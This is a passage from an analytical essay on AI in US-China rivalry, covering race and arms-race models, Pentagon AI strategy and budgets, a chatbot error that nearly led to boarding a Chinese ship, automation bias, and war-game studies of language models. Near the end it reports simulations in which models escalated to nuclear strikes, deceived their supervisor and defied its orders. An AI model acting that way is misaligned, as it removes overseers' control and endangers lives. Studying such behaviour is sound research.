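1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 99 per cent when m is 50.

In their main example, which sets enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6, and secrecy is more dangerous below that. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gives little advantage, so well-matched rivals who can see each other's capabilities become careful again. Under secrecy, much of the risk comes from weak states that gamble because they suspect they are behind, and luck has less effect on their behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race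 Experiment* (2026) supports this part of the argument, though in a simplified setting.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race as an example of secrecy between rivals that are far apart. It fits their model loosely, because the United States only believed it was behind, and because the result was a larger arsenal rather than the accidents the model is about. The atomic bomb fits better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, spending rose sharply and American scientists concealed their work. They went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable.

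Both models concern knowledge of a rival's capability, which has a different effect from knowledge of what the rival is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose advances raise a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did. If the firms cannot reliably see who has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will quit first. Verification could therefore reduce the danger by showing that a rival has halted a project, even where news of its exact progress would make both sides rush.

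### Whether AI will expose what states hide

AI may make it harder for governments to keep secrets. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, such as how a weapon works. AI might infer a social secret by combining scattered data about how people behave. It might also rediscover a technological secret without anyone stealing it, much as researchers working openly discovered an encryption method that British intelligence had kept secret for years. Pruet and colleagues present these as possibilities and give no example of AI uncovering a state secret.

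The missile gap suggests a limit to what combining data can do. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, reported that they could not make full use of the material they already had. He thought that doubling or tripling the number of analysts would probably not speed up progress much over the next year. An AI system that read everything might have given more weight to the missing construction workers, but it could not have photographed the launch sites.

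If AI does reveal more, the effect will depend on what it reveals. Knowing how many forces a rival has can reassure a government, as the satellite photographs did, but knowing where those forces are at a given moment makes it possible to destroy them in a first strike. American planners feared such a strike in 1960, when the joint estimate covered how soon a first salvo of Soviet missiles could damage most US bomber bases. Pruet and colleagues point out that better knowledge can also embolden a government by making it confident of victory.

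Missile submarines are the most important case. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on these submarines being hard to find. Researchers are trying to use AI to pick out a submarine's faint magnetic signal and to combine data from different sensors. Pruet and colleagues also describe early promise in using AI to find materials for more sensitive detectors, but no confirmed breakthrough.

An attacker would need to find nearly every submarine. Suppose a state has ten at sea and its rival has a 95 per cent chance of locating each one. If the searches are independent, the rival has about a 60 per cent chance of finding all ten, and a single survivor could still retaliate. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, the chance of finding all ten is only about 90 per cent. However, a new kind of sensor might expose all ten at once, and the searches would then not be independent.

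A state can fear a rival's AI system even if the system does not work. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system's attempts to find submarines and mobile missiles. Rendall and colleagues reply that states might still be quick to fire in a crisis if they feared, even without good reason, a first strike.

### Which case fits American and Chinese AI

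Hiding progress is most dangerous when it leads a rival to overestimate a programme, or when a weaker state gambles because it cannot tell how far behind it is. The danger of revealing progress is greatest when two hostile states are close and a slight lead decides the outcome. For now, the AI competition between the United States and China looks more like the missile gap, when the United States overestimated Soviet missile strength, than like such a close race.

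In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to be first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks). Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who assume an all-out Chinese effort are repeating the mistake of concluding that a rival has a programme because it could carry one out. But this judgement about China could be wrong, because outsiders do not have access to the Chinese leadership's plans or its estimates of American AI.

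A small lead in AI may also not last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key AI ideas would leak even under security like the Manhattan Project's, which Soviet spies penetrated, and that rival teams would stay close behind. In the race model, this suggests low decisiveness, in which case openness about capabilities is safer.

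Leaders' beliefs could still make disclosure dangerous. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that takes this literally has a reason to cut corners when a rival is close. The danger would grow if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months decided who won. News that the two rivals were only weeks apart might then make both governments rush.

In that situation, each state would do better to reveal its safety measures and the overall scale of its programme than its latest results. Keeping safety work secret has another drawback. Hatz cites an argument by Zaidi and Dafoe that secrecy harms deliberation inside organisations and undermines the trust that cooperation needs.

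## Arming out of fear

A government that cannot measure a rival's AI must still decide how much to spend in response. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modeled decisions of this kind in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), using a pair of equations to describe the rivalry between Europe's alliances before 1914. In these equations, fear can produce either a stable level of arms or a build-up with no limit.

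### Richardson's equations

If x stands for one state's arms and y for its rival's, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a state adds to its arms. For the first state, this depends on three terms:

- ky is the reaction to the rival. The more arms the rival has, and the more strongly the state responds to them (k), the faster it arms.
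- −ax is cost or fatigue. The state has to pay for the arms it already has, and its taxpayers tire of doing so (a).
- g is the standing grievance, meaning hostility or ambition that would make the state arm even against an unarmed rival.

The letters l, b and h play the same parts for the second state.

Suppose the two states are identical, with a = 2 and g = 10. Their arms stop changing when each has g/(a − k), which is 10 when k = 1, 20 when k = 1.5 and 100 when k = 1.9. If k is 2 or more, cost no longer outweighs reaction, and arms grow without limit. Raising a to 3 while k stays at 1.9 lowers the level to about 9, so a build-up can shrink even if both sides remain just as afraid.

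The next table shows how arms grow if both states start with none and the coefficients are yearly rates.

| Reaction (k), with a = 2 and g = 10 | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 39 | 86 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 200 | No limit |
| 2.1 | 11 | 65 | 639 | No limit |

A year or two of rising AI budgets can't show whether a rivalry will level off, because one that will looks almost the same after one year as one that never will.

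Mistakes about the rival's arms also have a large effect. Suppose k is 1.5, but each state believes the other has 25 per cent more arms than it does. Each then behaves as if k were 1.875, and arms settle at 80 instead of 20. During the missile gap, American agencies overestimated the number of Soviet missiles by far more than 25 per cent.

### Which terms AI could change

AI is most likely to raise k, because it widens what a government may count as its rival's arms. Data centres can serve both companies and armies, so a nervous government may react to its rival's whole AI industry. It may also react faster if it thinks a delay of a few months could be fatal. AI that helped states monitor arms control agreements, a use Rendall and colleagues mention, would lower k.

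AI's effect on cost is harder to predict. Private investors have paid for much of the computing that armed forces want to use, and a cheap drone can sometimes do the work of an expensive aircraft. Both reduce the burden of arming, which lowers *a*. However, the largest AI data centres are expensive, and a legislature can refuse to pay for them.

Most of the grievance between the United States and China is older than modern AI. The two countries would quarrel over Taiwan even without AI, but the island's large share of the world's advanced chip production raises the stakes. Companies that sell to armed forces also add to the grievance term g, because they want orders whatever the rival does.

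Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The states in the model do not bargain, learn or notice that the other side is frightened. The model counts bomb shelters and bombers as the same kind of arms, and in it a build-up can never deter an attack. The equations cover only how many arms states acquire, not whether they go to war.

### The American build-up

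On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". The strategy sets up seven projects, each with six months to give a first demonstration. One pairs elite units with technologists to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for battle management, including decisions about striking targets. A third is meant to turn intelligence about foreign weapons into new American weapons "in hours not years". A fourth gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

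Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. He created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to remove. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. The race models of Armstrong and colleagues assume that competitors will give up safety for speed, and a defence secretary has now accepted that trade in writing. This is some of the most direct evidence for the amplification claim, because an official gives AI competition as the reason for loosening a check.

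The Pentagon's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year is harder to interpret. In April 2026 it asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that $75 billion of this was for drones and defences against them. An official who briefed reporters called it the largest such investment in American history, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Most of the drone money was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced an earlier drone programme named Replicator (Breaking Defense, 2026). The group's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

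That comparison exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all the department's spending on unmanned systems, including training and maintenance, so some of the money would presumably have gone to other offices before. Not all drone spending is AI spending, either, since human pilots fly many drones by remote control. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists the clearest AI item, $46 billion for computing infrastructure that the government would own.

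Congress has been slow to provide the money. The administration put $350 billion of its request, including the $46 billion and most of the drone money, into a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk reports that House appropriators called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its own bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that late in the year Trump insisted his total "cannot be cut", but that the reconciliation bill appeared unable to advance.

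The appropriators argued that regular purchases belong in the annual budget, where Congress can plan for them. They were not trying to stop an arms race, but their objections make it harder to turn fear into weapons, which has the same effect as raising *a* in Richardson's equations.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular task. Yeni Safak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it will have "service-like authorities". Combatant commands usually rely on the army, navy and other services for equipment, so such powers could let the new one buy and develop its own systems. Governments rarely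 set up such commands and rarely abolish them when a threat fades. The last new one was Space Command in 2019 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

Hegseth's reasons for the command concerned the cost of weapons and the pace of war more than a rival's AI. The United States has long relied on very expensive systems, while cheap drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. He also credited "superintelligence", the administration's new name for AI, with helping to spread low-cost precision weapons. A foreign analyst who understood the word as researchers use it would badly overestimate what the Pentagon has.

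Four days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is a coordinating body with no troops or laboratory. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists among its members the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research, Emil Michael. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It is also meant to keep the United States in the lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

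Clayton now oversees the agencies that estimate China's progress in AI while leading an effort to stay ahead of China. In 1960 the Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, also produced the highest estimates of Soviet ones. Nothing public suggests that Clayton has slanted an estimate, but his two roles create a similar conflict of interest. The force he leads is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so its report could give some weight to the views of people who worry more about the technology than about losing the lead.

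### Chinese programmes and spending

China publishes no comparable budget for military AI. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, when it reached about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion. Outside estimates are higher because the official figure leaves out some military spending. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In its 2019 defence white paper, it described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon and accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries, so at least in public, Beijing says it is also reacting to a rival.

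Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University made one of the few detailed estimates of Chinese military AI spending in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). They searched more than 66,000 purchasing records published by Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies in 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. From these they estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The uses included autonomous vehicles, maintenance and the analysis of surveillance data. The public records omit secret contracts, and the estimate predates the spread of large language models, so current spending is probably higher. The $1.6 billion is not comparable with the $54.6 billion American request, which covers drones of every kind and which Congress has not approved.

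Building military AI is different from racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues infer from public behaviour that China is not yet racing. China does not obviously talk or act as though it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Neither country has imposed the level of secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. Washington has even loosened its export controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This would be strange if it believed that the first to build superintelligence would win everything. As evidence against their view, Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

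### Whether this is an arms race

Hegseth's strategy refers to "the AI arms race". Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals building up their militaries unusually fast in response to each other. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition in AI was not an arms race. AI, he wrote, is a general technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Countries adopt such technologies throughout their economies, and nobody would call the spread of electricity an arms race. He added that military AI made up less than 1 per cent of the American defence budget and that military spending was growing more slowly than in past arms races. He still thought the competition dangerous, because armed forces might rush systems into service without proper testing.

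Scharre's argument about technology has held up better than his argument about money. The $46 billion request for AI infrastructure alone is about 3 per cent of the $1.5 trillion total. His warning about testing looks stronger after the January strategy. But companies and consumers still account for most use of AI, and a country that gave up military AI would keep building data centres.

One way to test for an arms race is to compare growth in military spending. The political scientist Paul Diehl counted a mutual build-up when both sides' spending had grown by about 8 per cent a year over three years. If Congress granted the American request in full, that single increase of 42 per cent would be enough to meet the threshold, since it averages 14 per cent a year over three years. China's official spending has grown slightly too slowly to meet it. The American increase also includes missiles,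 ships and pay, so even if both countries clearly met the threshold, that would be little evidence about AI.

It is also unclear how much each side is responding to the other. The public text of Hegseth's strategy mentions adversaries and enemies but names no country, and much of the enthusiasm for drones comes from the war in Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI because they show what works and spread it. The paper describes arms race dynamics as already observable and says that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange knowledge through a network. It assesses the direction of the effect and warns against inferring that the effect is large.

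Richardson's model is somewhat reassuring if only one side reacts strongly. Two states that differ reach a stable level of arms when the product of their cost terms, ab, is greater than the product of their reaction terms, kl. With the earlier values for cost and grievance, if the United States reacts at k = 1.9 and China at only l = 0.5, American arms settle at about 13 and Chinese arms at about 8. If China came to react as strongly as the United States, both would end up at 100. A one-sided build-up is therefore fairly easy to contain, and the American government has a selfish reason not to persuade China that it must race.

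Studies have reached different conclusions about whether arms races make war more likely. Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and reported in 1979 that arms races had preceded 28 of them. Of those 28 disputes, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics replied that he had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. When Diehl corrected for this in 1983 and measured arms races differently, only a quarter of the disputes that followed mutual build-ups led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no mutual build-up before them. Susan Sample reanalysed the data in 1997 and found that build-ups did make escalation more likely, though much less so in the nuclear age.

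Such studies also cannot easily separate cause from effect, because governments that expect a war will arm for it. Build-ups most plausibly add to the danger when rivals already have something to fight over. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which probably weakens the link between build-ups and war, but they are also in dispute over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

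### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, has examined the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world permanently. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the claim is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying behind it comes from the technology industry.

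The AI industry benefits from the belief that China is about to win, because it makes regulation look reckless and public spending on AI look prudent. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The Trump administration likewise cites the risk of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulating AI. The Pentagon benefits as well. Hegseth used the speech announcing the new command to ask Congress for the $350 billion reconciliation bill.

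Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats because they had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies. AI companies fit that description, since they know more than most officials about what frontier models can do. Some who promote the story probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. The industry's interests are also divided. Companies that train models may want to keep advanced chips out of China, where chipmakers would like to sell them.

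A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Arms manufacturers would have gained from warnings about Germany in the 1930s, and the warnings were correct. When a source has an interest in a claim, it is useful to ask for evidence the source doesn't control, such as the satellite photographs of 1961. For Chinese AI, such evidence might include chip purchases, electricity use and the models Chinese companies release. This evidence would not reveal the leadership's intentions, but it would make a wildly exaggerated estimate harder to defend.

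The narrative of an AI race could also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that if it takes hold, China may feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now. Chinese officials can read Hegseth's strategy and Trump's announcements, and they have as much reason as the Americans to prepare for the worst.

### The case for building up

The best argument for arming starts with the fact that the United States has a real rival. China has a large military, a military budget that grows every year, and a claim to Taiwan that it has not ruled out enforcing by war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that a weaker state can be attacked, and that cheap unmanned systems can help it hold out against an enemy with more tanks and aircraft. If similar weapons persuaded Beijing that an invasion of Taiwan would fail, they would prevent a war. If the American government waited for proof of China's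 intentions before building them, the proof might come too late.

The effect of restraint depends on why the rival is arming. In Richardson's model, if one state holds its arms fixed at x, the other's settle at (lx + h)/b. Take b = 2 and h = 10 again. A frightened rival, with l = 1.9, will have 14.5 units of arms if the first state has 10, but only 5 if the first state has none. A rival that arms for its own purposes, with l = 0.2, will have 6 units if the first state has 10 and 5 if it has none. Disarming would achieve almost nothing against this second rival and would give up whatever deterrence the arms provided. Much of the dispute between supporters and opponents of the build-up depends on whether China's l is high or low, and the public evidence is too poor to settle it.

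Falling behind could be especially damaging in AI if, as some people fear, an early lead became permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead would also make AI safer. A country that was comfortably ahead could slow down and use part of its lead for safety work at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. This fits one result of the race models, in which a leader that knows its lead is secure takes full precautions.

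Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accepted American terms or lost a confrontation with losses Washington could bear. An American monopoly on such a system could also help a dictator at home. Above all, the government would have to use its lead to work on safety. The January strategy instead aims to extend that lead and accepts imperfect alignment in order to do so.

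The case for deterrence does not depend on Aschenbrenner's plan, and it supports some kinds of spending much better than others. The Senate committee's bill includes $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones. Such defences help against an aggressor and give a frightened rival relatively little to fear, although an army can also use them to protect an invasion force. A system that plans attacks faster than people can review them may also deter, but a frightened rival is far more likely to conclude that it needs one too.

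## AI advice in decisions about force

A system that plans attacks makes war more likely only if officials act on its plans. Most military AI has more routine uses, such as sorting intelligence, drafting reports and suggesting options, but its output can also push officials towards force. A model may report a danger that does not exist or recommend a needlessly violent response to a real one. In the best-known case so far, a chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo.

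### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made this public on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relied on four unnamed sources.

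The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American commando forces. According to Ynetnews, citing CNN, the analyst entered information about the ship's manifest into a chatbot. The information had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

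All four sources said that the military had moved to intercept the ship, but perhaps not all of them knew the details. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says two of them mentioned an armed boarding party and the other two mentioned aircraft already in the air, while Ynetnews attributes both details to all four. The Jerusalem Post also says an analyst discovered that AI had produced the report, whereas Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says officials did. These outlets all drew on CNN, so their articles do not independently confirm the story.

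One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Investigators could check whether the report was false, but they could only guess how close the two countries came to war. That depended on what Beijing would have done, and it might only have protested.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify where it was bound. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* adds that the chatbot could have been a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nothing has emerged about how anyone verified the report before it reached the people preparing the operation. It is also unclear why officials took a second look. The case is evidence that the military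 can restrain itself if a rule required that second look, but not if the military was lucky that somebody happened to be suspicious.

Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked Hegseth and Clayton to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning output that sounds credible but is false.

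In late October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the near miss in a letter to Trump and requested a closed briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. A White House official neither confirmed nor denied CNN's account, saying only that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

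The Chinese state newspaper Global Times treated the incident as a reason for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety. Its article, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), cites Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. There is no public information on whether Chinese intelligence analysts have made similar mistakes with chatbots.

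### How the error gained authority

The chatbot's answer became more credible as it moved through the military, although nobody had found new evidence for it.

| Step | What reportedly happened | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | A chatbot combined the manifest data with public and secret sources | A wrong answer now appeared to have secret evidence behind it |
| Drafting | AI put the finding into the standard report format | Readers could not easily tell that a chatbot had done the analysis |
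| Circulation | The report went out across the military | Officers treated it as ordinary intelligence |
| Preparation | Aircraft took off and an armed party got ready to board | Little time remained to ask questions |
| Review | Officials examined the report and its basis | They found the error and stopped the operation |

The drafting step may have done the most harm. Readers of a formal intelligence report assume that an analyst has compared the sources and considered other explanations. Writing such a report used to require some of that work, so the format was a rough sign that someone had done it. A language model can produce the format in seconds, whether or not anyone has.

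Three former intelligence officers make a similar point in The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*. Two of them once ran well-placed informants who filled gaps in their own knowledge with inference. The informants' confident reports passed review for months before parts of them proved wrong. The officers advise handling AI like such a source, by finding out where it tends to make things up and continually testing its reliability on the particular task.

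Officials told CNN that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different AI tools under inconsistent safety standards, with no single procedure for verifying AI output before an operation. The senators add that the administration has revoked the October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security.

Even rare errors matter when AI is used heavily. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million people used its GenAI.mil service and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If there were 20 million prompts and one in 100,000 put a false claim into an intelligence report, there would be 200 false claims, and a review process that caught 99 per cent of them would miss two. One of CNN's sources said the ship was not an isolated case.

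Critics also blame AI for a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that, according to FedScoop, killed 123 children. The senators' letter cites press reports that a targeting platform used outdated geographical data for a strike in Minab, Iran. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish these failures. If the reports are right, the error came from the data, and a human planner using the same data could have made the same mistake. AI would still have made matters worse if it left people less time to notice that the data was outdated.

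### Automation bias

The officials who stopped the boarding overcame automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, studied this bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied how they described the adviser, including how thoroughly it had been tested.

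As expected, trust in AI depended on what people knew about it, but it did not simply rise or fall with knowledge. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too heavily, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This is a problem for a department that wants to give three million people access to AI, because a short training course could move many of them from too much suspicion to too much trust.

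The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Professional analysts have more training, but they also face deadlines and superiors who want results. Identifying an aircraft is also simpler than judging a cargo from fragments of intelligence, where a chatbot can give a persuasive argument along with its answer. The experiment did include people outside the United States, but ordinary Chinese and Russian respondents reveal little about their countries' officers.

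People have died in war because crews deferred to machines. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. The crews had only moments to decide, whereas intelligence analysts usually have longer. But several veteran officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts used to AI tools may be more inclined to trust them.

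Automation bias can lead to worse decisions even when an AI system is more accurate than human analysts. Suppose analysts make a serious mistake in 10 per cent of their reports, and reviewers catch nine out of ten. Commanders then receive a bad report 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose an AI system makes serious mistakes in only 5 per cent of reports, but reviewers trust it and catch only four out of ten. Commanders then receive a bad report 3 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why an agency needs to test its analysts and the software together rather than rely on a vendor's accuracy score, which covers only the software.

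*Spies Adopt AI But Doubts Arise About Its Reliability* describes studies in which people relied on AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Telling people that a model makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check its answers.

### War games between models

An official can also get bad advice about what to do despite having accurate intelligence. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in a crisis. Later work usually starts from an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024).

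"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024) describes simulations in which one language model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The researchers tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. Each turn, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action by how much it escalated or eased the conflict.

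| Type of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews experiments in which five AI models played conflict games. All five showed statistically significant escalation early in the games, and some of it was sudden and hard to predict. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally chose violence or a nuclear strike. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most dangerous, though agencies would be unlikely to ask it for advice.

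The weights strongly affect the scores. One nuclear attack counts as much as 15 acts of posturing, and it takes 30 conciliatory acts to cancel it. That is reasonable for measuring danger, but a few extreme moves can raise an average steeply. Since one model controlled all eight countries, any peculiarity it had affected all eight. The models are now several generations old.

The problem persists in later models. Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 of them, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5, to test whether a model would take a catastrophic action or deceive its supervisor. Fujimoto and Benz report that models did both without instruction and sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models with better reasoning were no safer. However, Xu and colleagues designed the simulations to put the models under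 severe pressure, so the results show that such behavior is possible but provide little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs, each as the leader of a nuclear-armed state. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions formed a 30-rung ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents that sometimes made an action more violent than the one the model had chosen.

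In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and usually smaller yields than the weapons meant for an enemy's cities. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. The ladder included eight forms of concession or surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The models also bluffed and reasoned about whether their opponents were bluffing.

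Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have behaved better. Reid Pauly's study of American war games from the Cold War, *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), offers a rough comparison. He found that the officials and experts who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But those games had different rules and scenarios, and many of the players knew that their colleagues would judge them. A language model can at most detect that it is in a game, and it doesn't face that social pressure or fear death.

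The simulations also gave models control over the use of nuclear weapons, which governments have not done. The United States and China have both said that humans should keep that control. A model is more likely to influence a nuclear crisis by summarising information for the people in charge. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces uses AI to interpret incoming information for commanders, and also includes nuclear command and communications. A president who saw only a model's summary might make the final decision but still depend heavily on the model.

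### How models compare with people, and with each other

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, tested national security experts and language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. More than 100 experts played in teams, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated similar teams. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each available action, but gave no overall escalation score.

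The models' choices in the game broadly matched the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the instructions strongly affected what they chose. When the models simulated a discussion among the players, the players agreed with each other far too easily, which may matter more for real advice. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. A stubborn dissenter gives a cabinet a chance to catch a mistake, and a model that only imitates a meeting does not provide that protection. These results come from a single scenario and from models that agencies no longer use, and experts in a game do not have to answer to voters or allies.

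Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested how much advice varies between models in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). Specialists wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and seven models chose a response to each from a short list. In the escalation scenarios, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models chose more forceful responses on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. A ministry that switched to another supplier's model could therefore get more or less forceful advice, perhaps without noticing the change.

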